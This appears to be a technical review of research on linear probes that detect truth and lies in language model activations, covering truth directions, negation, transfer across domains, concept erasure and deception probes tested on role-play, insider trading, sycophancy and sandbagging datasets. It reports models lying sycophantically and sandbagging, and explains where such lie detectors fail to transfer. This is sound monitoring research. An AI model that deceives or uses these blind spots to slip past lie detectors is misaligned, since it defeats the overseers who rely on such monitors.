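TTPD uses t_G and a polarity direction q, rather than t_P. The direction q separates affirmative from negated statements, whether they are true or false. TTPD includes it because the best threshold along t_G differs slightly between the two polarities, and a weight on q shifts the threshold to match. TTPD is therefore a linear probe confined to a subspace with k = 2, with weights w = v₁t_G + v₂q.

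Bürger and colleagues chose to describe the subspace with t_G and t_P, rather than with separate truth directions for affirmative and negated statements, because some statements behave like neither kind. True and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separate along t_G but not along t_P. On two sets of these comparisons, TTPD was 98% and 99% accurate, while logistic regression on the full activation was 90% and 92% accurate. The accuracy of logistic regression also varied widely between training runs.

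### Results under a small and a large shift

The main comparison included two other methods: the difference of class means with a fitted threshold, and contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no truth labels and looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over repeated training runs.

| Method | Unseen topics | Role-played scenarios |
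|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2% | 93.8 ± 1.5% |
| Logistic regression, full space | 94.6 ± 0.7% | 79 ± 8% |
| Difference of means | 92.2 ± 0.4% | 90.5 ± 1.5% |
| CCS | 84.8 ± 6.4% | 73 ± 12% |

Bürger and colleagues first tested the probes on one topic left out of training. Those statements were close in form to the training statements, and TTPD had no advantage over the full-space probe.

The second test was much further from the training data. Llama 3 8B played characters such as an estate agent whose buyer asks about pests. Each of 26 scenarios came in two versions, one of which gave the character a reason to lie, such as hidden termites and a sales target. One of the researchers sorted the 208 replies by hand, and the test used the 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful replies. TTPD's gain appeared in this test and came mostly from the lies. It detected 91% of them, compared with 57%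 for logistic regression.

Most of the difference between TTPD and logistic regression comes from the direction each one uses. Lies and truthful replies separated almost perfectly along t_G, with an AUROC of about 1.00, compared with 0.86 along logistic regression's direction. TTPD's remaining errors were mostly lies that fell on the wrong side of its threshold. Bürger and colleagues suggest that logistic regression transfers worse because it learns the direction and the offset together, while TTPD fixes the direction first.

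But the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of restricting the subspace. The difference-of-means probe scored only about 3 points below TTPD on the role-played replies, and on balanced data it reads the same direction as t_G. So TTPD's 15-point gain over logistic regression seems to come mostly from how it estimates the truth direction, and only a little from adding the polarity coordinate.

The role-play test is also small. The standard deviations reflect retraining on different samples of statements, not the choice of scenarios, and the 104 replies came from at most 52 prompts. On 18 lies that the researcher considered ambiguous, TTPD scored 59% and logistic regression 68%. A probe might have detected the reason to lie instead of the lie. TTPD correctly classified 82% of the honest replies from characters with such a reason, but there were only six such replies.

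### The mixture depends on the layer and the model

Bürger and colleagues studied a single layer of each model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the fraction of truth-related variance along each direction. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 and t_G for 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues used in Llama 3 8B, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more and t_P's share was falling.

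These shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths of the vectors, so the formula above predicts that a probe trained on affirmative statements will rank negated ones backwards in early layers and correctly in later ones. The measurements match this prediction. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on the negated ones in layers 4–10, and transferred well from the middle layers on. The study concludes that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing. Marks and Tegmark had earlier found a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the truth directions for city statements and their negations were at first opposite, then perpendicular and finally aligned.

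Generalisation across negation also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four types of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, topic by topic. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient threshold. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the more capable models, the type of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the models, which they say don't represent truth consistently across negation. However, they tested only one layer per model, and in the 8B model it was layer 12, where t_G and t_P are about equally strong. Some of the failures might have disappeared at a later layer.

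### Is there more than one truth direction?

Two other studies find more dimensions, though they define a truth direction differently. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that control a model's answers. They asked models to judge statements with "Yes" or "No" and used gradient descent to find several perpendicular directions at once. Adding any of these directions had to change the answer to a false statement to "Yes", and deleting it had to change the answer to a true statement to "No", with little effect on responses to unrelated instructions. A concept cone is the set of all weighted sums of such directions with no negative weights.

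Yu and colleagues tested 64 random directions from each cone. In Qwen2.5-7B, deleting a direction sampled from a five-dimensional cone flipped 100% of the correct answers, and in Gemma-2-9B it flipped 97.3%. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100% with two dimensions to 27.1% with five. These results show that many directions can change the answer, but not that a probe along any of them would transfer. The correct answer to a true statement was always "Yes", so a direction that only made "Yes" more likely would also have passed the test.

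In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) question whether true and false lie at opposite ends of one axis. They added a third class, "neither", for statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They trained separate linear probes on 16 models to pick out true, false and "neither" statements. The directions for true and false weren't opposites. Their effective rank averaged 1.93 out of a maximum of 2, whereas exact opposites would have one close to 1.

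This doesn't rule out a single axis for ordinary statements. The probes for true and false statements both have to reject the invented ones too, which gives their directions a shared component. That component makes the directions less opposed, even if true and false are exact opposites along one axis.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested TTPD. Steering along its direction changed the models' outputs almost as much as steering along their own probe's direction, but TTPD transferred poorly between their datasets. This may be partly because the test included "neither" statements, which TTPD wasn't designed to recognise. They added a rule that labels a statement "neither" when its TTPD score doesn't clearly indicate true or false.

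In *Testing the Limits*, a probe trained on simple city statements at layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B transferred to negations and "and" statements, but not to claims that require more work, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on a two-city version had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city task, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city task itself. The prompt's wording also affected the direction. A probe trained on simple factual statements with "Is the following correct?" before them and "Answer:" after them was almost perpendicular to one trained on the bare statements. Even without such changes, Ying and colleagues found truth directions that work in only some domains.

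### The nuisance has to be known

Bürger and colleagues could separate t_G from t_P because they already suspected that polarity mattered. Levinstein and Herrmann had identified the failure on negated statements. The word "not" made each statement's polarity easy to label, and inserting it produced a balanced dataset. This method does not remove a nuisance variable that nobody has thought of, so the probe still picks it up.

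*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a group that includes Bürger, shows how this happens. The group trained full-space logistic regressions on affirmative and negated facts and tested them on Llama 3.3 70B. In one test, the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, and the answer supplied was either correct but in the wrong format or wrong but in the right format. A probe trained on bare statements had an AUROC of 0.070, and one trained on statements in a chat format had 0.105, so both almost always ranked the wrong answers as more truthful. In the chat training data, the user asks for a fact, so a true statement also follows the instruction, and balancing affirmative and negated statements does not separate truth from compliance.

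von Klinski and colleagues then added training questions in which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. The new probe scored 1.000 on the brackets test. It also scored 0.980 at telling the model's normal answers from false ones it gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther, compared with 0.628 for the bare-statement probe and 0.899 for the chat version. But they had to identify compliance as a problem first, and they expect that many more such nuisances exist.

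Vicidomini's experiments suggest that labels are sometimes unnecessary. He took the differences between the activations of paired true and false statements, mixing affirmative and negated pairs without marking which was which, and computed the main direction of these differences. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. The method found the polarity-sensitive direction because the data contained both polarities and t_P was the longer vector in that model. A researcher who assumed that the main direction represented truth would be wrong, and would need at least a few statements with known polarity to notice the mistake.

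## General and domain-specific truth directions in one model

The two-dimensional model explains why truth probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. Probes also fail to transfer between domains when negation is not involved, and some researchers conclude that models have several separate notions of truth. Ying and colleagues propose a middle position, the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. On this view, the same activations contain some directions that track truth in every domain, some that track it in several, and some that track it in only one. A probe trained on one domain may read a mixture of these.

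### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B. They collected true and false claims of five types:

| Type | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
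| Fictional | Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers | Captain America's real name is Tony Stark |
| Ethical | A wrongful act, judged "This is wrong" | The same act, judged "This is not wrong" |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four sets, with about 1,200 claims in each. It made claims false in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or substituting wrong information, so no single type of edit identifies the false claims. The 4,000 ethical examples come from an existing benchmark. Each claim or judgement appears as the model's reply to a short prompt.

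Two further datasets concern lying. To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice science questions, first alone and then with the biography of an expert user who stated a preferred answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's. The honest control uses the same biography and question, but the user prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't separate lies from honest replies by detecting agreement.

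Llama changed its answer under pressure only 8.5% of the time, and more often when it had assigned its first answer a lower probability. Some of the changes labelled as lies could therefore be honest revisions. Ying and colleagues kept only cases where the first answer had a probability above 0.5. Keeping only cases where that answer was correct led to similar results.

In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt contains an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the reply is a true or false factual statement. A true statement counts as a lie because it goes against the instruction, and a false statement counts as honest.

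### Where the probes transfer

The probes were logistic regressions on layer 33 activations, averaged over the reply. Ying and colleagues chose this set-up because it transferred well among the five truth types, so they hadn't tuned it for the lying datasets. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 within its own domain.

A probe trained on any of the five types also worked on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional claims had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims. The probes transferred unevenly to the roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging datasets, and their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the two new lying datasets. Probes trained on the new lying datasets also transferred poorly to the five types. The AUROC was 0.60 from sycophantic lies to definitional claims and about 0.28 from expectation-inverted lies to the five types.

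A score close to 0.5 on the expectation-inverted dataset suggests that a probe mixes literal truth with whether the reply follows the instruction. A probe that read only literal truth would score near 0, because the dataset's labels are reversed, while one that read only instruction-following would score near 1. Von Klinski and colleagues found the same confusion between truth and compliance in their own probes.

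Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. Because it worked on both ordinary facts and the expectation-inverted statements, it can't have been reading literal truth alone. "Truth direction" is therefore a loose name for the direction it learned, which could represent honesty in context, compliance or some combination of features.

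### What a failed transfer shows

Ying and colleagues argue that factual errors and sycophantic lies could share a direction despite an AUROC of 0.55, because training can miss a direction that exists. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for honest replies and −1 for lies in both domains. A second coordinate separates the classes even more widely in the source domain, but in the target domain it is noise with a standard deviation of 1. A source probe that gives these coordinates weights of 1 and 10 then produces target scores of ±1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Its AUROC on the target is about 0.56, although the first coordinate alone would give an AUROC of 1.

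The joint probe is their evidence that a general direction exists. The evidence is stronger for the five truth types. A probe trained only on definitional claims also classifies empirical ones, so the two domains must share a direction.

For the lying datasets, only joint training gives good results, and a joint probe can succeed by adding up unrelated directions. If honesty is encoded along (1, 0) in one domain and (0, 1) in another, and the unused coordinate stays constant, then a probe along (1, 1) is correct in both. Ying and colleagues tested the joint probe on new examples from the domains it was trained on, so its success could reflect either a shared direction or a sum of separate ones. They suggest that general directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones, and warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained probe.

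### Comparing probes by their scores

If probes fail to transfer because they point in different directions, a measure of the angle between them should predict the failures. The usual measure is the cosine,

cos(w_A, w_B) = w_A·w_B / (‖w_A‖ ‖w_B‖)

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Ying and colleagues' data, it was near zero for most pairs of domains, whether or not the probes transferred. They replaced it with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

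cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the target data, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations. The measure is therefore the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the target activations barely vary along some direction, the probes can disagree about it without affecting the result.

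The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose that in the target data the first coordinate is +10 for honest replies and −10 for lies, while the second is unrelated noise with variance 1. Then Σ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. A probe trained on the target has weights (1, 3), which classify the data almost perfectly because the noise is small. The table compares this probe with two source probes.

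| Source probe | Ordinary cosine | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −3) | (1 − 9)/10 = −0.80 | (100 − 9)/109 = 0.83 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1) | 3/√10 = 0.95 | 3/√109 = 0.29 | 0.50 |

The ordinary cosine similarity to the target probe is close to 1 for the useless probe and close to −1 for the good one. The Mahalanobis cosine correctly ranks the good probe higher.

Across all pairs of domains, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A follow-up paper by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extends the result to two smaller models, three more layers, and datasets on gender and general language tasks. R² for the Mahalanobis cosine was above 0.93 in every case, while R² for the ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06.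 Ignoring the correlations between coordinates and using only each coordinate's own variance lowered R² on the original truth data from 0.98 to 0.44.

They also derive why the relationship is nearly a straight line. Let s be the gap between the two classes' mean scores on the target, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. With balanced classes and normally distributed scores,

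AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the target probe separates its own classes very widely, then

cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

The cosine and the AUROC both rise steeply near s = 0 and flatten out at large s, so the AUROC increases almost linearly with the cosine. As s goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the cosine goes from 0 to 0.45 to 0.71 and the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.76 to 0.92.

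The second formula is also the correlation between the source probe's scores and the true labels, coded as +1 and −1. This makes the near-perfect fit less surprising, because the predictions of a target probe that classifies almost perfectly nearly match the labels, and a source probe whose scores correlate with the labels has a high AUROC.

The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. Computing it requires target activations and a probe trained on target labels, and the same data could be used to measure the source probe's AUROC directly. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest that an unsupervised method such as CCS could supply the target direction, but they leave this to future work. The relationship is also weaker when the target probe is a difference of class means, with R² falling to 0.79.

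### Transfer and the alignment of class differences

A separate line of theory reaches a similar formula from the class means. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider a concept that appears in two contexts, such as shape in red objects and in blue ones. Let u_source and u_target be the differences between the class means in the two contexts, and let α be the ordinary cosine between them. The probe is the unit vector along u_source. Once the target data are centred on the midpoint of their two class means, the classes' mean scores are

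±‖u_target‖α/2

If the scores within each class are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the error rate is

error ≈ Φ(−‖u_target‖α/(2σ))

If the target classes are 4σ apart, the error is about 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0. At α = −0.5 it is 84%, because the probe ranks the classes backwards. The formula applies to centred data, and centring requires some knowledge of the target, so the formula, like AUROC, leaves out errors caused by a misplaced threshold.

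The quantity ‖u_target‖α/σ is the same s as before, so transfer depends on both the ordinary cosine α and σ, the spread of the target activations along the source probe. Two source probes with the same α can transfer very differently if one of them also picks up a lot of unrelated variation.

Yang and colleagues split each class difference into a shared part g and a context-specific part c, so that one context has g + c and the other g − c, up to a common factor. If the two parts are perpendicular,

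α = (‖g‖² − ‖c‖²)/(‖g‖² + ‖c‖²)

In the truth model, t_G and t_P have this structure. If t_G and t_P were perpendicular, the negative cosine that Vicidomini measured would imply that t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

They then solve exactly for how α changes while a simple linear network learns. Let ν be the ratio ‖c‖²/‖g‖², measured once in the network's inputs (ν_in) and once in its training targets (ν_out). After long training,

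α = (1 − √(ν_in ν_out))/(1 + √(ν_in ν_out))

So alignment becomes perfect if either the inputs or the targets have no context-specific part. The network is far simpler than a language model, but they could test a prediction of the theory on Gemma 4 E2B. The theory implies that common non-linear functions inside a network weaken alignment, so they removed the non-linearity from the feed-forward step just before the activations they read. Alignment improved for all 18 bilingual concepts, such as English versus Spanish. Probe transfer improved or held steady for 17 of them, but the average gain was only about one percentage point.

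### Isolating directions with stratified INLP

High transfer between two domains doesn't rule out further directions that work in only one of them. To look for both kinds, Ying and colleagues adapted iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a concept-erasure method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe and scale its direction v to unit length.
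2. Remove that direction from every activation, replacing x with x − (v·x)v.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat.

Each round's probe can use only directions perpendicular to those of all earlier probes. One round is rarely enough, because other directions usually still carry some of the information. Ravfogel and colleagues developed the method to remove gender from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, though a small non-linear network still predicted it with 85% accuracy.

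Ying and colleagues ran INLP in stages, a version they call stratified INLP. They first trained on all domains together and removed five directions. They then removed three directions shared by definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims, and six shared by all of these except logical claims. (The paper's appendix gives different counts for these middle stages.) Finally, they extracted four directions from each domain separately. The early stages isolate directions that work across many domains, and the last isolates any label information left in a single domain.

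The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next few also did well in every domain. The directions from the final stage were accurate in their own domain and mostly near chance in the others. So the activations contained both general and domain-specific directions, although ordinary training on single datasets hadn't separated them.

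These results don't establish that the domain-specific directions represent truth. A direction that predicts the label in only one dataset also fits the definition of a spurious feature. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that a language model wrote most of the claims, which may have introduced such features. However, most of the domain-specific directions they tested in steering experiments did affect the model's answers.

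### Erasing one domain with LEACE

To find directions shared by some domains but not others, Ying and colleagues used a different erasure method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). It rests on a theorem in *LEACE* (2023). No linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess, by the usual loss functions, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The method makes the means equal in three steps: whiten the activations, remove the direction that correlates with the label, and undo the whitening. For two classes with mean difference δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, the steps combine into

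x_new = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the activations. The formula measures how far x lies along Σ⁻¹δ, the direction of the linear discriminant, and shifts x along δ to compensate. Of all the linear edits that equalise the means, this one changes the activations least on average.

A probe trained after the erasure can use only weight vectors with w·δ = 0, which again form a subspace with k = d − 1. INLP instead removes the direction a probe has learned, which can differ from δ. In Marks and Tegmark's example, truth lies along (1, 0), unrelated noise lies along (1, 1), and logistic regression tilts towards (1, −1). One round of INLP leaves the direction (1, 1), along which true and false statements still differ on average, while LEACE leaves only (0, 1), along which their averages are the same.

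*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal means don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. If four positive examples score 3, −1, −1 and −1 and every negative scores 0, both means are zero but the AUROC is 0.25. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, however, the AUROC on the erased domain fell to about 0.5.

They erased the truth information of one type at a time from all the activations, then retrained and retested every probe. Probes on the other domains still did almost perfectly on their own data, so none of them had needed the erased direction for that. Transfer between some pairs of domains was unaffected, but between others it failed completely. If erasing logical truth breaks transfer between two other domains, the probe would have relied on a direction that logical claims also used. If transfer survives, the two domains share something that the erasure did not remove.

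To summarise these patterns, Ying and colleagues fitted a model that gives each possible group of domains its own block of dimensions. The largest blocks belonged to groups of three to six domains, rather than to single domains or to all of them. The fit penalises the total size of the blocks, which favours sharing because one block shared by four domains can account for transfer among all four. The exact sizes are therefore less informative than the uneven failures themselves.

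### Near-perpendicular directions across tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from similar evidence. They trained probes to predict whether Qwen2.5 7B had answered a question correctly, using seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Correctness differs from honesty, since a wrong answer can be the model's best guess. The probes transferred among general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere.

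Most pairs of probes had an ordinary cosine below 0.5. The exception was the pair for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two general-knowledge datasets, at over 0.7. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and even 0.3 would be a substantial overlap, because two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size. Azizian and colleagues nevertheless describe all the other pairs as near-orthogonal. The cosine also explained only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC a probe lost by transferring, and Ying and colleagues attribute this low figure to the choice of measure. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even lower cosines for three benchmarks, with none above 0.31 in any of five models, but it also uses the ordinary cosine.

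Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, in which most weights are zero. For most pairs of tasks, the non-zero weights overlapped by less than 15%. This is weaker evidence of separate directions than it looks, because sparse training tends to keep only one of several correlated coordinates. Two tasks could share a direction and still produce probes with non-zero weights on different coordinates.

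Azizian and colleagues' tests on combined tasks avoid the problem of measuring angles. Probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. A mixture of 16 small non-linear probes did no better than the linear one. In another test, they confined a probe to the subspace spanned by the other six tasks' directions and fitted its six coefficients with target labels. It still did worse than the probe trained on the target task without this restriction, so the other tasks' directions didn't contain everything useful for the target. The spectrum hypothesis predicts a shortfall too, because each task would also have directions of its own.

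A probe trained on all seven tasks at once performed nearly as well as the task-specific probes, much like Ying and colleagues' joint probe. Adding up the seven separately trained weight vectors worked about as well. Azizian and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions are perpendicular, since overlapping ones would interfere. But adding the vectors would also strengthen any component they shared, so the result doesn't establish that the directions are perpendicular. It does show that a probe can work on many tasks without being trained to find a shared direction.

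The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Both find that single-domain probes fail on some other domains, that one probe can cover all the domains it was trained on, and that probes transfer well between similar kinds of task. The clearest evidence against a fully general direction is the poor performance on a task left out of training.

The choice of layer may also matter. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that arithmetic truth keeps developing through the late layers, after factual truth has separated from polarity. Comparing the two at a single layer may therefore measure them at different stages of processing.

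### Base models and chat models

Ying and colleagues also tested whether sycophantic lying is separate from other kinds of falsehood before chat training, by comparing base models, trained only to predict text, with the chat models made from them by further training. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. The probes' directions were also less similar in the chat models.

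They suggest that post-training moves the model's representation of sycophantic lying further from its representations of other kinds of falsehood, and that this might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison shows only that the two changes occur together. Transfer was already weak in the base models, so post-training doesn't account for the whole gap.

The result also depends on how strongly the probe's weights are penalised. In two Qwen models, the difference between base and chat versions appeared only when Ying and colleagues raised the penalty from 10⁻⁴ to 1. Since the penalty favours high-variance directions, the two versions may differ mainly along those directions.

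### Probes that survive a change of model

Further training can also rotate a direction without harming the probe that reads it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to a chat version and a reasoning version of each model. DeepSeek had made the reasoning versions by distillation, training each base model on text written by a stronger one.

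The training data came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests use the same alarming words, such as killing a computer process and killing a person. The direction from the mean safe activation to the mean unsafe activation rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between a base model and its successors, but the probe's AUROC on held-out types of XSTest prompt changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second prompt set, OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

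The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC. If each class were spread equally in all directions and rotation were the only difference, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation available in the successor, where θ is the angle of rotation. For the distilled models, this formula gives 82–86%, but the probes kept 88–98% of the separation. One likely reason is that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. An ordinary angle doesn't account for this, which was also a problem in the comparisons between truth probes.

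Tsatsos also measured 38 directions based on labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts, so the change wasn't specific to harmful requests. His finding doesn't conflict with the drop in transfer to sycophantic lies, because he compared the same concept across models, while Ying and colleagues tested whether a probe for one kind of falsehood works on another within the same model.

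Changing the dataset hurt these probes' performance much more than changing the model did. The base models' probes had AUROCs of 0.878–0.931 on XSTest but 0.669–0.840 on OR-Bench, where they flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. At a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

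## Selecting principal components with target labels

Stratified INLP needs labelled data from many domains. A researcher with only one labelled dataset can still split its activations into principal components and let the probe read only some of them. Yoo and Skapars tried this on deception probes in a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They first asked how well a source-trained probe could do if its designer used target labels to choose the components.

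### The set-up

The experiments use activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where Ying and colleagues had found the best transfer between domains. They average the activations over each response's tokens into one activation per response. Roleplaying is the source, and the two insider trading datasets and sandbagging are the targets.

Yoo and Skapars standardise all activations, including those from the targets, with the source's means and standard deviations. They run PCA on the standardised source activations, keep the top 100 components and fit logistic regressions to the coordinates along them. The baseline is a full-space probe on the standardised activations. Every probe uses a penalty setting of λ = 10.

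The paper uses the top 100 components because they should be easier to describe in words, not because they were expected to transfer best. This is because lower-numbered components align more closely with the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to represent activations using a few active features). The second half of the paper relies on such descriptions, which a language model writes and scores.

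After dropping the responses that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous, they had these examples:

| Dataset | Honest | Deceptive | Ambiguous (dropped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying (source) | 59 | 172 | 140 |
| Insider trading report | 194 | 61 | 218 |
| Insider trading confirm | 38 | 84 | 29 |
| Sandbagging | 375 | 246 | 379 |

The source therefore has 231 examples, only 59 of them honest. Activations from 231 examples can vary along at most 230 directions, so the top 100 components cover nearly half of the directions in which the source varies. Dropping the ambiguous responses also makes the test easier than real monitoring, because a deployed probe would have to score them too, and they made up 46% of the insider trading report data.

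### The information is present

The full-space probe did reasonably well on insider trading confirm, moderately on insider trading report and poorly on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then trained probes on the target labels, using the same 100 source components. They split each target into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Target | Full-space probe, source labels | 100 source components, target labels |
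|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading confirm | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

A probe can fail on a target because the activations don't contain the relevant information, or because the probe reads the wrong direction. The last column rules out the first explanation. If no direction in the 100-dimensional subspace separated honest from deceptive responses, a probe confined to it would have scored about 0.5 on the held-out examples, whatever labels it was trained on. The components come from the source activations alone, so PCA on the source kept the information, and the probe failed because of the choice of weights.

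As with the target-trained probes of Natarajan and colleagues, these directions may partly reflect spurious features of each target.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, made the same kind of diagnosis for image classifiers. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on several domains, froze its features, and fitted a new linear classifier on data from those domains and the test domain. Accuracy was about 10–15% higher than with the best existing methods, and usually close to that of a whole network trained on the same data. To check whether the large number of features alone explained this result, they repeated the procedure on the pretrained network's features without fine-tuning. This did not ensure good accuracy, so the useful features had come from training on the other domains.

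### The greedy search

If a good direction exists inside the subspace, source labels might be enough to find it once the misleading components are gone. Yoo and Skapars looked for a suitable set of components with a greedy search:

1. Start with an empty set of components.
2. For each component not yet in the set, add it temporarily, fit a logistic regression to the source data using only the components in the set, and measure the probe's AUROC on the target.
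3. Permanently add the component that gave the highest AUROC.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no remaining component raises the AUROC by more than 0.001.

The probe's weights always come from the source labels, and the target labels affect only which components it may read. Yoo and Skapars ran the search on four fifths of the target examples and tested the resulting probe on the remaining fifth, again rotating through all five parts, to avoid scoring a set of components on the examples used to choose it.

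On average, the search kept 15 components for insider trading report, 8 for insider trading confirm and 14 for sandbagging. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on insider trading report and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. These gains are 97% and 86%, respectively, of the difference in AUROC between the full-space probe and the probe trained on target labels.

The greedy search's advantage on the two harder targets depends on which components it keeps and can't be explained by their number alone. Using fewer components might help by itself, because it gives the probe less room to fit noise. To control for this, Yoo and Skapars trained probes on the same number of components, chosen for highest variance. These probes matched the greedy search on insider trading confirm, where the full-space probe already did well, but fell far behind it on the two harder targets.

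The stopping rule is lenient for the smaller datasets. Four fifths of the insider trading confirm dataset contains about 30 honest and 67 deceptive responses, which form roughly 2,000 honest-deceptive pairs. An AUROC gain of 0.001 corresponds to about two pairs, so a component can enter the set by correcting the order of three pairs. The last few components in each set may therefore have been selected by chance. This should do little harm to the held-out score, but it makes it hard to interpret exactly which components were selected.

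### Why simple rankings fail

The search takes a lot of computation and needs target labels, so Yoo and Skapars checked whether a simpler rule would pick equally good components. They ranked the 100 components by their influence on a probe's score, measured as the absolute weight multiplied by the component's standard deviation. They made one ranking with a probe trained on the source and another with a probe trained on the target. They took the top components from each ranking, refitted the weights on the source labels and tested on the target. They used 13, 7 or 14 components, to match the size of the set that the greedy search found on the whole target dataset.

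The source ranking transferred about as well as the full-space probe, as expected, because the components with the most influence largely determine that probe's score. The target ranking did well on insider trading report, did worse than the greedy search on insider trading confirm, and fell below 0.5 on sandbagging.

The last result seems odd, since that ranking used sandbagging labels to find the components that best separate sandbagging responses. A small calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose the components are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 within a class. Let a_j be the gap between the average deceptive and the average honest response along component j in the source, and let b_j be the same gap in the target. A difference-of-means probe trained on the source gives component j the weight a_j. On the target, the gap between its average scores for the two classes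 is

Σⱼ a_j b_j

where the sum runs over the components it may read. A component helps if a_j and b_j have the same sign and hurts if they have opposite signs. Here is an example with three components:

| Component | Source gap a | Target gap b | a × b | Target AUROC using it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.5 | −2 | −1 | 0.08 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |

The source ranking puts A first because A has the largest source gap. The target ranking puts B first because B's target gap is the largest in absolute value, but B's weight, which comes from the source labels, has the wrong sign. Only C's source and target gaps agree, and neither ranking puts C first. A probe that reads all three components has an AUROC of 0.38. The greedy search would choose C because it tests each component with the weight derived from the source labels.

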